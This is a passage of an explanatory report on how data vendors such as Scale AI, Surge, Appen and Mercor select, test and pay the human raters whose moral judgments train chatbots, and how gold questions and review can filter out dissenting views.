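# How data vendors' quality control and pay shape the moral judgments AI models learn

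## What a rater does and who checks the work

AI developers train chatbots in two broad stages. A model first learns to produce text from a very large body of existing writing. People then judge its output, and the developer trains it further on their judgments. Some judgments concern accuracy or style, and others are moral, such as whether a reply could help someone do harm, whether a joke is offensive, or what a person facing a hard choice ought to hear. Developers buy much of this work from data vendors, companies that recruit, test, pay and supervise the people who do it. These people are also called annotators, labelers, contributors or tutors, but this report calls them raters. It calls the developer that orders the data the client.

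### One question on its way through the chain

Suppose a client wants its chatbot to handle personal dilemmas better. In one test prompt, a user writes that a close friend has admitted stealing money from the shop where he works, and asks whether to report him. The client's model produces two replies. Reply A advises the user to tell the owner, who is losing money and has a right to know. Reply B advises the user to talk to the friend first, give him a month to pay the money back, and go to the owner only if he refuses. Both replies are polite and free of factual errors, but they differ over how much loyalty should count against fairness to the owner. Careful people disagree about that because their values differ, so this is a contested item. If Reply B had offered tips on hiding the theft, nearly all careful people would have chosen A, and the item would have been a clear one.

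The client sends a vendor the prompt, the two replies and written guidelines that tell raters how to judge them. A rater opens the task on the vendor's platform, reads both replies and picks one. A rater in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had compared two models' answers to the same prompt while working for Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. His account appears in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation that drew on more than 50 interviews.

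Raters seldom know whom they are working for. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier hides clients and projects behind code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and an Outlier rater said that the company strictly forbids raters to discuss their suspicions. At Mercor, a newer vendor, managers on one project spoke only of "the client", according to a rater with the pseudonym Katya in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature. The secrecy hardly matters for an algebra question, but it matters for the stolen money, because the rater cannot tell whether the reply is meant for a legal information service or for a companion app popular with teenagers. Unless the guidelines are explicit, she also cannot tell whether the client wants her own opinion or her best guess at the client's.

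A reviewer checks the rater's work. On Katya's project, each task took hours and then went to other workers for another check. A reviewer can accept an answer, send it back, or override it with a different one. Vendors also run checks that need no reviewer: gold questions (test items with an answer fixed in advance), timers, and comparisons between raters who judged the same item. The vendor then merges the remaining answers and delivers them. By then, the argument about the friend may be reduced to one row in a file, with the prompt, the two replies and the letter B.

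### What raters produce

That letter is a preference label, a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. It is quick to make, but it doesn't show whether the rater chose B out of loyalty or because B was better written.

Some tasks record more of a rater's judgment than a choice between two outputs does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) lists several: raters may rank a set of outputs, explain what is wrong with one, or supply an example of a correct one. A rater may also score a single reply, or a whole conversation, on a scale. Katya did this in her second Mercor job, assessing chatbots' conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Judging tone is partly a moral matter,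 because people differ over what counts as disrespect.

A rater's moral view enters the data most directly when she writes the model answer herself, and a reviewer who dislikes that view has to rewrite the answer. Some vendors also ask specialists to write medical cases or legal questions hard enough to make the model fail, and then to correct its answers.

The remaining type of task is the rubric, a checklist that a person or another model can use to score any reply to a given prompt. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote plausible user questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the standards that made the answer ideal. A rubric for the stolen money might award points for mentioning the harm to the shop owner, for not insulting the friend, and for noting that legal duties to report vary from place to place. If the rubric also includes "recommends a specific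 course of action", training rewards a chatbot that gives advice, but without that line a hedged answer (one that balances views, adds warnings or declines to take a position) can score full marks.

### How labels become behaviour

Training on such judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and González Barman and colleagues describe it in three steps. First, the client collects the feedback. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts by scoring each response. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last step doesn't require raters, so the reward model's scores replace their judgments on prompts that no rater has seen.

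A little arithmetic shows what becomes of disagreement here. In the standard form of reward model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If 70 of 100 raters choose B, the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is about 0.85. If review raises that number to 95 before the client sees the labels, the gap is about 2.9. Training favours B in both cases, but other merits of a reply, such as clarity or attention to what the user asked, can outweigh a lead of 0.85 much more easily than a lead of 2.9. The 30 raters who preferred A could only narrow B's lead, and review removes most of that effect.

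### Who the vendors are

Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, has the most complicated ownership. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, and that Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang stepped down as chief executive to lead Meta's AI laboratory but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said at the time that it would remain independent. Meta's shares carry no votes, but a newswire item of December 2026, 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), describes Wang as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. It lists EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Defense Department as clients. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which AlgorithmWatch counted among Scale's customers in March 2025, before Meta's purchase, but it names only four clients, so this is weak evidence that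 any of them has left.

Most of Scale's raters for language models work through Outlier, which describes itself as part of the Scale family and says it has tens of thousands of contributors. Labeling may not remain Scale's main business for long. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) reported in July that sales of AI applications were on course to overtake the data business within 18 months.

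Surge AI grew without venture capital. It has passed $1 billion in revenue, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers and supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that takes these figures from Fast Company. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* groups DataAnnotation and Micro1 with Surge, Outlier and Mercor as labour middlemen for developers such as OpenAI and Meta.

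Appen is older, founded in 1996, and trades on the Australian stock exchange, so more information about it is public. It claims a crowd of over a million freelancers covering more than 235 languages. It also employs people on site. Its centre in Cavite, in the Philippines, had about 1,400 data workers when Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, began assessing it. Fairwork names Amazon, Salesforce and Nvidia as Appen's clients. On its CrowdGen platform, formerly Appen Connect, Appen invites freelancers to enter their age, gender, location, languages and dialects so that it can match them to projects. A vendor with such profiles could record which sorts of people gave which answers, though the client might not receive that information.

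Appen's business has also shifted toward China. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) show that Appen China brought in $76.2 million of the company's $119.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly two thirds. The workers in Cavite serve clients from the United States to China, so the same rater may apply one country's idea of an offensive reply in one job and another country's in the next.

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform and now supplies doctors, lawyers and other specialists to AI developers. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026, twice the figure of a year before. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that companies building foundation models (the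 large general-purpose models behind chatbots) provided about 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of the year. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Because Mercor earns most of its income from a few developers, it has little commercial reason to dispute their guidelines.

Among the smaller suppliers, Handshake AI places students, graduates and professionals, while experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on the British platform Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Snorkel AI sells finished datasets rather than hours of labour, so its clients are one step further from the people who made the judgments.

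### Human labels, rubrics and AI graders in 2026

Preference labels no longer dominate the trade. According to a 凤凰网 feature, chatbots trained on raters' scores became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, while models that write software improved quickly because a computer can run code to check whether it works. Developers wanted a comparable test for financial analysis and advertising copy, so they paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write rubrics describing good work. A model can then apply a rubric repeatedly without human supervision. Developers can go further and have a model judge responses from general principles, with no human criteria for the particular prompt. Both practices count as AI-generated feedback.

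It is hard to quantify how far this has gone. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, told Reuters that all the data developers get value from will have some human input for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need synthetic and automated methods. CNA carried the interview in September in *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. At Snorkel, he said, experts devise the tasks and grading rubrics while AI does much of the quality control. Ratner's company sells this mixture of human and automated work, and he gave no proportions. Still, his account fits the rest of the market. Surge specialises in preference data from experts and has grown very large on it, Katya was scoring conversations by hand, and newer investment is going into rubrics and simulated work environments where software can check the result.

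Moral items are the least likely to be graded without any human judgment, since no program can check whether someone should report a friend. But the number of people who make that judgment varies. Several raters may label the same pair of replies, and any disagreement will show in the tally. A rubric may come from only one writer and one reviewer, and a model then applies their view of loyalty to every reply it grades.

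### Telling a careless rater from one who disagrees

Vendors have good reason to check raters' work, since some raters click through without reading. González Barman and colleagues list bad feedback among the known weaknesses of the method, such as a malicious rater giving high marks to clearly unethical responses. They also argue that a model needs raters with different outlooks, and that its output can be balanced even if individual raters each have a definite stance. Both points are sound, but they conflict when a vendor has to decide whether a rater's unusual answers are mistakes.

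Suppose a vendor scores raters on 20 two-way choices, 12 clear and 8 contested, and has an expected answer for each. A careful rater whose values lead her to disagree with the vendor on every contested item matches only the 12 clear answers and scores 60 per cent. A rater who shares the vendor's values but reads only one item in five and guesses the rest also scores 60 per cent on average, because she gets right the fifth she reads and half of the other four fifths. A vendor that looks only at the total will treat the two alike. On the contested items alone, the careful rater does worse than guessing, matching none of the 8 expected answers when guessing would match 4 on average.

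The example is extreme, since few people disagree with a vendor on every contested item. But a rater who disagrees on half of them scores 80 per cent, the same average score as someone who reads only three items in five and guesses the rest.

The pattern of misses separates the dissenter from the careless rater. The dissenter's misses all fall on contested items, while the careless rater's fall on both kinds, with nearly five of her eight on questions that nobody who had read them would get wrong. But the vendor must first sort its items into clear and contested, and the sorter's own values influence that judgment. Repeating an item later with the two replies in the opposite order also helps, because a guesser often changes her answer and a person with a view usually keeps it. Asking for a written reason helps too. Each of these steps takes paid time, which a client in a hurry may not want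 to buy.

Raters also respond to being checked. At Appen's Cavite centre, where workers must meet targets for both output and quality, one in five respondents to Fairwork's survey struggled to meet them and were reprimanded by supervisors when they failed. The survey was voluntary and reached about 9 per cent of the workforce, so the fraction is rough. But a rater in that position who thinks the friend deserves a month's grace, and suspects that the expected answer is to report him, can protect her score by giving that answer. She will then appear in the vendor's records as a careful worker who fully agrees with the guidelines, without the vendor having removed her or overridden any of her answers. The question for each step in the chain is therefore how much of the raters' real disagreement remains in the data once the vendor has finished with it, and how much has been replaced by the view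 of the vendor or its client.

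## Deciding whose moral judgment the labels should carry

When a vendor replaces its raters' moral views with the client's, it may spoil the data or deliver what the client paid for, depending on why the client wanted people's judgments. Clients seldom state that reason. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). A quality check that suits one of these purposes can ruin data bought for another.

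### Three reasons to ask a rater

Coyne calls the simplest reason for hiring raters "extension." The client's designers know what they want but cannot judge every reply themselves, so they hire people to judge as they would. A rater comparing the two replies about the stolen money should ask which one the designers would pick, regardless of her own view of loyalty. If she picks B and they would have picked A, they can simply change her answer, because its only purpose was to match theirs.

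A client may instead want evidence from raters about things they know and its designers don't. This could be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most users would find Reply A cold. A designer who disagrees with the raters then has a reason to reconsider.

The third possibility is that raters have authority, a right to settle how the chatbot behaves. Their verdict gives the client a reason to act even if the client thinks it is wrong, much as a losing party has reason to accept a vote. Coyne thinks a group of raters gets this authority by being a random or representative sample of the public, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", and probably only if the client consents. The client may consent implicitly through how it sets up the raters' role. Coyne doesn't think anyone gets this authority just by taking the job.

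Coyne finds examples of extension, evidence and authority in the technical literature. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, which is extension. That year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups of raters determine a model's verdict, and in what proportions.

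### What each reason requires of a vendor

Coyne draws out the consequences for four decisions that every vendor has to make.

| Reason for asking | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check answers | How to merge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold questions; agreement between raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
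| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Agreement between raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people sensitive to what the community thinks | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the share of raters giving each answer |
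| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

The merging column is the least obvious. Coyne accepts a single verdict on factual items partly because of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If five raters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, and with 25 raters about 85 per cent. The theorem applies only if there is a right answer. If the client wanted to know what people think, a single verdict loses the finding, which is how the raters split.

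For the same reason, Coyne would drop agreement as a measure of quality when raters represent a population. On contested items, low agreement may mean that the vendor has recruited raters who represent that population well.

### When testing and overriding defeat the purpose

On this account, a client that wants extension can test raters against prepared answers, train them on worked examples and override them, since these steps only bring the labels closer to what the client would have said. A client that claims its raters have authority can't do this, because their authority depends on judging independently of the client. Coyne calls mixing authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

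Coyne names three ways a client can go wrong by mixing purposes. Self-defeat occurs when one part of the process undoes another, as when a client asks for community standards and then drops raters who disagree with its designers. Fragmentation comes from vague instructions. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of those words or the community's. Raters will guess differently, and the reward model then learns from answers to different questions. Misattribution occurs when a client's public account of its raters doesn't match what it does with them. A company that says it deferred to experts or to the public, but overrode them in private, appears to share responsibility for harm that is still its own.

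The argument about authority is mostly right, but Coyne's advice to avoid gold questions goes too far. A judge can dismiss a juror for sleeping through the evidence, but not for leaning towards acquittal. Similarly, a gold question on a clear item only tests whether the rater is paying attention. Coyne leaves room for this when he says that raters' discretion need not be unlimited and that their view of harm has to be reasonable. Gold questions start to conflict with that discretion when the vendor also sets the answers to contested items. Someone auditing a job that claims to represent the public should therefore ask to see which items have gold answers, which matters much more than how many there are.

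It is also unclear whether ordinary raters have any authority to lose. People who sign up for gig work are not a random sample of any population, and Coyne notes that suitably representative datasets are rare because they are expensive and developers rely on crowdworkers. These raters never had a public mandate, so a reviewer who overrides one of them on the stolen money isn't overruling the public. The fair complaint is that the labels are misattributed if the client later describes them as the public's values.

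### Whether a client may simply want its own policy applied

A client can reply that it is building a product and is entitled to decide how that product talks. Coyne takes this seriously and recommends extension for matters of style, because a company has a reputational interest in what its chatbot tells people and perhaps an interest in its own speech. He also argues that if designers defer to raters, each can blame the other when something goes wrong, whereas a company that imposes its own policy is clearly accountable for it.

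However, extension raises a worry about legitimacy because it leaves decisions that affect many people to a few designers whom nobody chose. Coyne thinks high-impact decisions need broader input, and he would handle each type of judgment differently. He would rely on raters' knowledge to settle whether advice on a medication is accurate, on community standards to settle whether repeating an offensive lyric is offensive, and on a representative group to decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. He includes the election question even though he thinks it has a factual answer, because refusing to answer it raises its own question of democratic legitimacy.

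The friend's theft is harder to classify. When reasonable people persistently disagree about a question and no independent standard settles it, Coyne allows either extension or authority and excludes evidence. Someone who believes there is a true answer about whether to report the friend would reject that exclusion and look for unusually wise raters. Coyne acknowledges that the choice is in effect metaethical, because it is about what kind of thing moral judgments are. A client commissioning labels is unlikely to resolve it.

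Still, the client's reply can hold, because a company may make it its own policy to follow what a community thinks. Its raters then carry out the company's wishes by reporting the community's views, and the vendor should recruit raters and combine their labels with that aim in mind. A community can also be given authority earlier, when the standards are chosen. Coyne describes a variant of constitutional AI (training in which a model judges replies against written principles) where a representative body, rather than the developer, chooses the principles. With human raters, a panel of citizens could similarly write the guidelines, and the vendor could then test raters strictly against them, because the raters' job would be to apply the panel's judgment. Narrowing the raters' views would do no harm there, provided that the panel was varied and the tests kept to what it had decided.

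*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers to complex questions about values often represent no genuine preference, and that researchers have worked on combining preferences without first checking that they exist. A rater who had never thought about a friend's theft before the task may choose B because she has to choose something. A client that wants extension can tolerate this, since its raters only need a good idea of what the client would say. For a client that wants a survey or a vote, it is a serious problem, and the client would do well to ask some questions twice to check that the answers are consistent. But a missing preference doesn't justify inserting the client's. A rater with no view is accurately recorded as a blank or "no preference", and an override would make her appear to support a policy.

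### Asking for opinions and asking for rules

The client has to put its reason for collecting labels into instructions that raters can follow. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to do this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, the automated handling of text). In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and the client treats the results like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their opinions aside and apply one belief written into the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues think either can be right, but that most datasets on subjective matters have fallen between the two, neither capturing a range of beliefs nor applying one consistently.

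Prescriptive labels suit a client that wants raters to extend its own judgment to more cases, and descriptive labels suit one that wants to learn a community's views or give raters authority. The match is loose because a client that tells raters to "give your own opinion" may treat their opinions either as information or as a decision.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly divided them into three groups of ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with an instruction to disregard personal feelings and a link to detailed guidelines. The control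 group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 0 meaning the agreement expected from random answers and 1 meaning complete agreement. Members of the control group agreed with one another no more than members of the group giving personal opinions did, and the disagreements within both groups were over much the same posts. Evidently it took the full guidelines, not just a definition and a question about "criteria", to stop people applying their own views.

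The researchers chose posts on which an earlier set of three raters had split two to one, so the gap between the groups is probably wider than it would be on ordinary material, which has many clear items. The experiment was small and used tweets rather than a chatbot's replies. It is still close to the right test for contested items, and it should make clients wary of reading high agreement as moral consensus. Because raters were assigned at random, there is no reason to think the prescriptive group held more uniform views on hate speech than the others, and its members agreed because they were following the same document.

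Surveying opinion properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters to get a representative picture of beliefs about a single item. One toxicity study they cite collected judgments from up to 641 people, but on only 15 examples. Several of the abuse datasets they reviewed used no more than three raters per entry, too few to show how opinion is divided in a population.

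A client can nevertheless buy descriptive labels through a commercial vendor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports on 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who were hired through a data-labeling platform and instructed to rank replies by their own "preferences, values, and interests". The paper contrasts this with the usual preference data, for which raters often follow an external rubric. A plain count of the labels should not be read as a vote of the five countries, because it gives extra weight to raters who completed many more conversations than the median of 26.

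### How guidelines carry the choice

Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in prescriptive annotation because it puts the chosen belief in writing, where people can examine and challenge it. But people can do this only if they can read the guidelines, and the best-known guidelines in this industry became public by accident or through the press.

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document, last updated in July 2024, that Surge had left open to anyone with the link. It gave safety guidance to the contract workers who train chatbots through Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation. Under this guidance, a chatbot had to refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general explanation if the user asked how people do it. It could tell a joke about gay people if the joke was not insulting, but had to refuse to write an essay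 claiming that gay people push an agenda. Surge also told raters to mark claims of AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

A careful person could reject any of these rulings. Someone might think the two burglary questions deserve the same answer, since a burglar can rephrase his. Thomas le Bonniec, who researches digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that the ruling on AI takeover showed a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. He may be right, but the ruling covers only whether claims about AI takeover count as dangerous content, and a person who fears a takeover could agree that talking about it is harmless.

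These rules are prescriptive, so a rater who follows them is applying someone else's policy. But the document's introduction also appealed to the raters' own opinions. Surge explained that most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before, and warned that raters who marked replies unsafe when they "personally think it would be fine" might be misreading the rules. A rater therefore had a reason to reconsider her label if her own opinion was more permissive. The passage that Inc. quotes has no matching advice for a rater who finds a permitted reply harmful. In a pool of raters with mixed views, guidance like this would tend to let the lenient opinions influence the labels but not the strict ones.

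Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted it. The company said the document was several years old, purely for internal research, and intentionally provocative in its examples, and Futurism also reported this reply. The July 2024 update was only a year old at the time, though Surge may have written the original much earlier. The claim about internal research is harder to assess, because the text is written for working raters but Inc.'s account doesn't tie it to a particular client's model.

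xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, gave its raters a more openly political brief. According to an investigation by Business Insider, which CBS News summarised, xAI instructed its "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents barred Grok from imposing an opinion that "confirms or denies a user's bias", and also from claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing the same reporting, adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's responses on feminism and socialism.

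This is coherent as extension. xAI employed the tutors to apply its outlook, and correcting a tutor who applied another would serve that purpose. But the instructions leave the hardest judgment open, because people who disagree about feminism also disagree about whether both sides have merit. A tutor has to guess where xAI draws that line, and the instruction about "woke ideology" is a strong hint. Coyne's objection from legitimacy applies fully here, because political controversy is where he most wants the public to decide. The accountability he credits to extension also depends on the developer openly owning its policy, but a news investigation revealed these instructions.

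When a developer hires a data vendor, raters may extend the vendor's judgment instead of the developer's, a possibility Coyne overlooks by writing as if a single set of designers stood behind them. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces part of another Business Insider report, on a spreadsheet listing which websites Surge's workers could and could not use while training Anthropic's model. They could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its involvement, and Surge declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is correct, the raters faithfully applied a choice Anthropic had never made, and the argument that extension keeps responsibility with the developer fails in such cases.

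Even raters with the same guidelines will disagree, and the client has to find out why before it treats disagreement as error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes. A rater may have misunderstood the task, for instance by judging the user's alarming question instead of only the chatbot's reply, which better training can fix. The policy may be ambiguous, in which case the client should rewrite it. Or raters may hold different values, and the client has to decide whose views to accommodate. The paper acknowledges that the last two causes often overlap, because clarifying a phrase such as "a sense of brotherhood" means choosing somebody's understanding of it.

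Their method for telling the causes apart needs no extra work from raters. They listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, had software mark which ones appear in each text, and fitted a simple model for each rater that uses those concepts to predict whether she will label a text unsafe. In tests with AI systems acting as raters, the models matched more than 80 per cent of labels. Such a model could show that one rater objects to any mention of weapons and another only to instructions for making them. But it can't show whether she objects because she finds such talk harmful or because she believes the client does, since both would produce the same labels. Even a good analysis of disagreement can therefore miss fragmentation of Coyne's kind, and the simplest protection is a sentence in the guidelines stating whose judgment the rater should give.

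It would also help to change the task slightly so that raters store the applicable guideline with each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on. If a rater could also mark that no guideline applied, the client would learn which cases its policy didn't cover, leaving her to rely on her own view. A reviewer who wanted to override her in those cases could not claim to be correcting a misapplied rule.

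## Screening raters with gold questions

Vendors often screen raters with gold questions, which have answers set in advance. They use them to decide whether to let a rater into a job, before a reviewer has seen any of her answers, and later whether to keep her. Appen explains its version in public help pages, in enough detail to follow one rater through it.

### One rater's path through Appen's tests

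On Appen's platform, whoever sets up a job writes its gold questions, which Appen calls "test questions". That person picks items that look like the rest of the data, sets the correct answer to each and writes a reason for it. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, with the correct answers spread evenly, so that a yes/no job has about as many yes answers as no answers.

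Suppose a job asks raters to compare replies to personal dilemmas, with ten items to a page. A new rater first takes a one-page quiz of ten gold questions. If she scores below the accuracy threshold, she gets no pay for the quiz and can never work on that job, according to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

If she passes, she moves on to ordinary items, but every page still contains one gold question and she doesn't know which it is. Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson for people setting up jobs, explains that the platform checks her answer against the job owner's and that each mismatch lowers her accuracy. If her accuracy drops below the threshold, the platform removes her, throws out her labels and collects replacements from a rater who has stayed above it.

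Throwing out a rater's earlier labels makes sense if she was guessing, because guesses are worthless on every item. It does more damage if she failed because she disagreed with the gold answers. Suppose she had judged 200 ordinary items before her last miss, including the one about the friend who stole money from the shop, for which she chose Reply B after thinking it over. That label is thrown out with the rest, although nobody has found anything wrong with it, and the rater who replaces it has a better record of agreeing with the job owner. Appen also lists discarded labels among the reasons a job costs the client more than its estimate.

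A rater sees each gold question only once, so the number of gold questions limits how many labels she can give. With 15 gold questions and ten items to a page, she uses ten in the quiz and has five left, which at one per page is enough for five pages and 45 ordinary labels. With 100 gold questions she could give 810, so a client in a hurry wants a lot of them. On a job that consists mostly of dilemmas, someone who has to write 100 gold questions will be tempted to include some whose answers careful people would dispute.

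Gold questions also train raters. When a rater misses one, she sees the question author's reason, and Appen advises authors to explain why the answer is right and why the alternatives are wrong. This is ordinary teaching when the question has a clear answer. But if the gold answer to the stolen money question is Reply A, "because the owner has a right to know", she learns which answer the client wants. The next time a dilemma sets loyalty against fairness, she can give that kind of answer instead of her own opinion and still pass the vendor's screening.

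Some jobs ask several things about each item, such as whether a reply is accurate, whether it is polite and whether it is too harsh on the friend. A rater who misses one part fails the whole gold question, but Appen tests raters only on the parts the author has answered. An author can therefore supply answers for accuracy and politeness and leave the moral part blank, and the gold question will still catch people who aren't reading.

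### When raters dispute the gold answer

Raters on Appen can contest a gold question, meaning that they object to how it was marked, whether or not the question divides people by their values. Appen's *How to* guide on monitoring test questions recommends that job owners start with the questions raters contest most. In one example, every rater had marked a tweet as negative, but the gold answer was neutral. The tweet was plainly negative, so the guide recommends correcting the answer. In another, a tweet had gained "likes" since the question was written, and the owner could accept the new number and forgive the raters who gave it. If too many people miss and contest the questions, Appen automatically pauses the job and emails the owner.

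These safeguards work well for mistakes that everyone can see, as in both examples, where the raters were unanimous. But when 30 per cent of raters miss a gold question because they care more about loyalty, the owner sees much the same result as when 30 per cent miss a good question through carelessness. If raters keep missing a gold answer that the owner believes is right, Appen suggests clearer instructions, new wording and better examples, all of which help raters arrive at the owner's answer.

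A newer version of the system leaves more to human judgment. Appen's *Quality Flow Test Questions* (2024), which announced it, explains that the job manager receives a notice when a rater falls below the threshold and decides whether to keep her and her work. Appen lists three possible reasons for a low score: the rater isn't concentrating, the gold answer is wrong, or the instructions are unclear. The list doesn't include a rater who understood the instructions but disagrees.

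For subjective gold questions, Appen advises accepting more than one answer. If one person calls a tweet "slightly positive" and another "highly positive", both can count as correct. This works on a scale because a rater who chooses "highly negative" still fails. But when the choice is between Reply A and Reply B, accepting both means no rater can fail.

Appen discourages clients from running surveys on its platform because its quality controls can't check subjective answers, and it warns against gold questions that have no correct response under the instructions. Yet its 2024 announcement promotes gold questions for both subjective and objective tasks, and suggests fixing the "best answers" in advance when raters compare a chatbot's outputs. The two positions are consistent if the client has written a policy for raters to apply, because the policy then determines the correct response. A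 client that wants to know what raters themselves think is running something close to a survey, and should heed the warning.

### What a pass mark does to a minority

A hypothetical quiz shows how much a few contested gold questions can change a pool of raters. The quiz has ten gold questions, three of them contested, and a pass mark of eight. On the seven clear questions, every rater matches the client's answer 95 per cent of the time, since even careful raters slip. On the three contested questions, raters who share the client's view also match the client's answer 95 per cent of the time, but dissenters do so only 10 per cent of the time.

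About 99 per cent of the raters who share the client's view pass. A dissenter who gets all seven clear items right still needs to match the client's answer on at least one of the three contested items. Her chance of getting all seven right is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, and her chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The chance of both is 19 per cent. Rarer combinations, such as one mistake on a clear item and two matches on contested ones, bring her total chance of passing to about 20 per cent.

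Suppose 1,000 people take the quiz and 300 of them are dissenters. About 692 of the other 700 pass, along with 59 dissenters, so dissenters fall from 30 per cent of applicants to about 8 per cent of raters. If 700 of the 1,000 were dissenters, about 138 of them would pass, along with 297 of the others, and their share would fall from 70 per cent to about 32 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how many of the ten items are contested.

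| Contested items in the quiz | Dissenters who pass | Dissenters' share of the pool, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 30% |
| 1 | 94% | 29% |
| 2 | 72% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% |

The sharp drop between two and three contested items comes from the pass mark, which allows two misses. Two contested items do more harm than the quiz alone suggests on a platform like Appen's, where testing continues during the work and a rater's average matters more than her luck on one quiz. If two in ten of the later gold questions are contested, a dissenter's accuracy settles at around 78 per cent. With a threshold of 80, many of the dissenters who passed the quiz will eventually fail and lose their earlier labels.

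Contested items don't make the quiz better at catching careless raters. A rater who shares the client's views but reads only two in three items and guesses the rest scores 80 per cent on average and passes this quiz 68 per cent of the time. With three contested items, she is more than three times as likely to pass as a careful rater who disagrees with the client on them. If the client replaces the contested items with clear ones, her chances stay the same and the careful rater's rise to 99 per cent.

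The 10 per cent match rate is invented, and real dissenters would often guess what the client wants. If they gave the client's answer to contested items 60 per cent of the time, about 83 per cent of them would pass and they would still make up 26 per cent of the pool. The pool would be varied, but the dissenters in it would have given answers they don't believe on most of the quiz's contested items, and they would have good reason to keep doing so in the work.

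### How developers screened raters between 2019 and 2023

AI developers have published a few accounts of their own screening, most of them several years old. In an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They noticed straight away that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, and the resulting low agreement complicated Scale's quality control.

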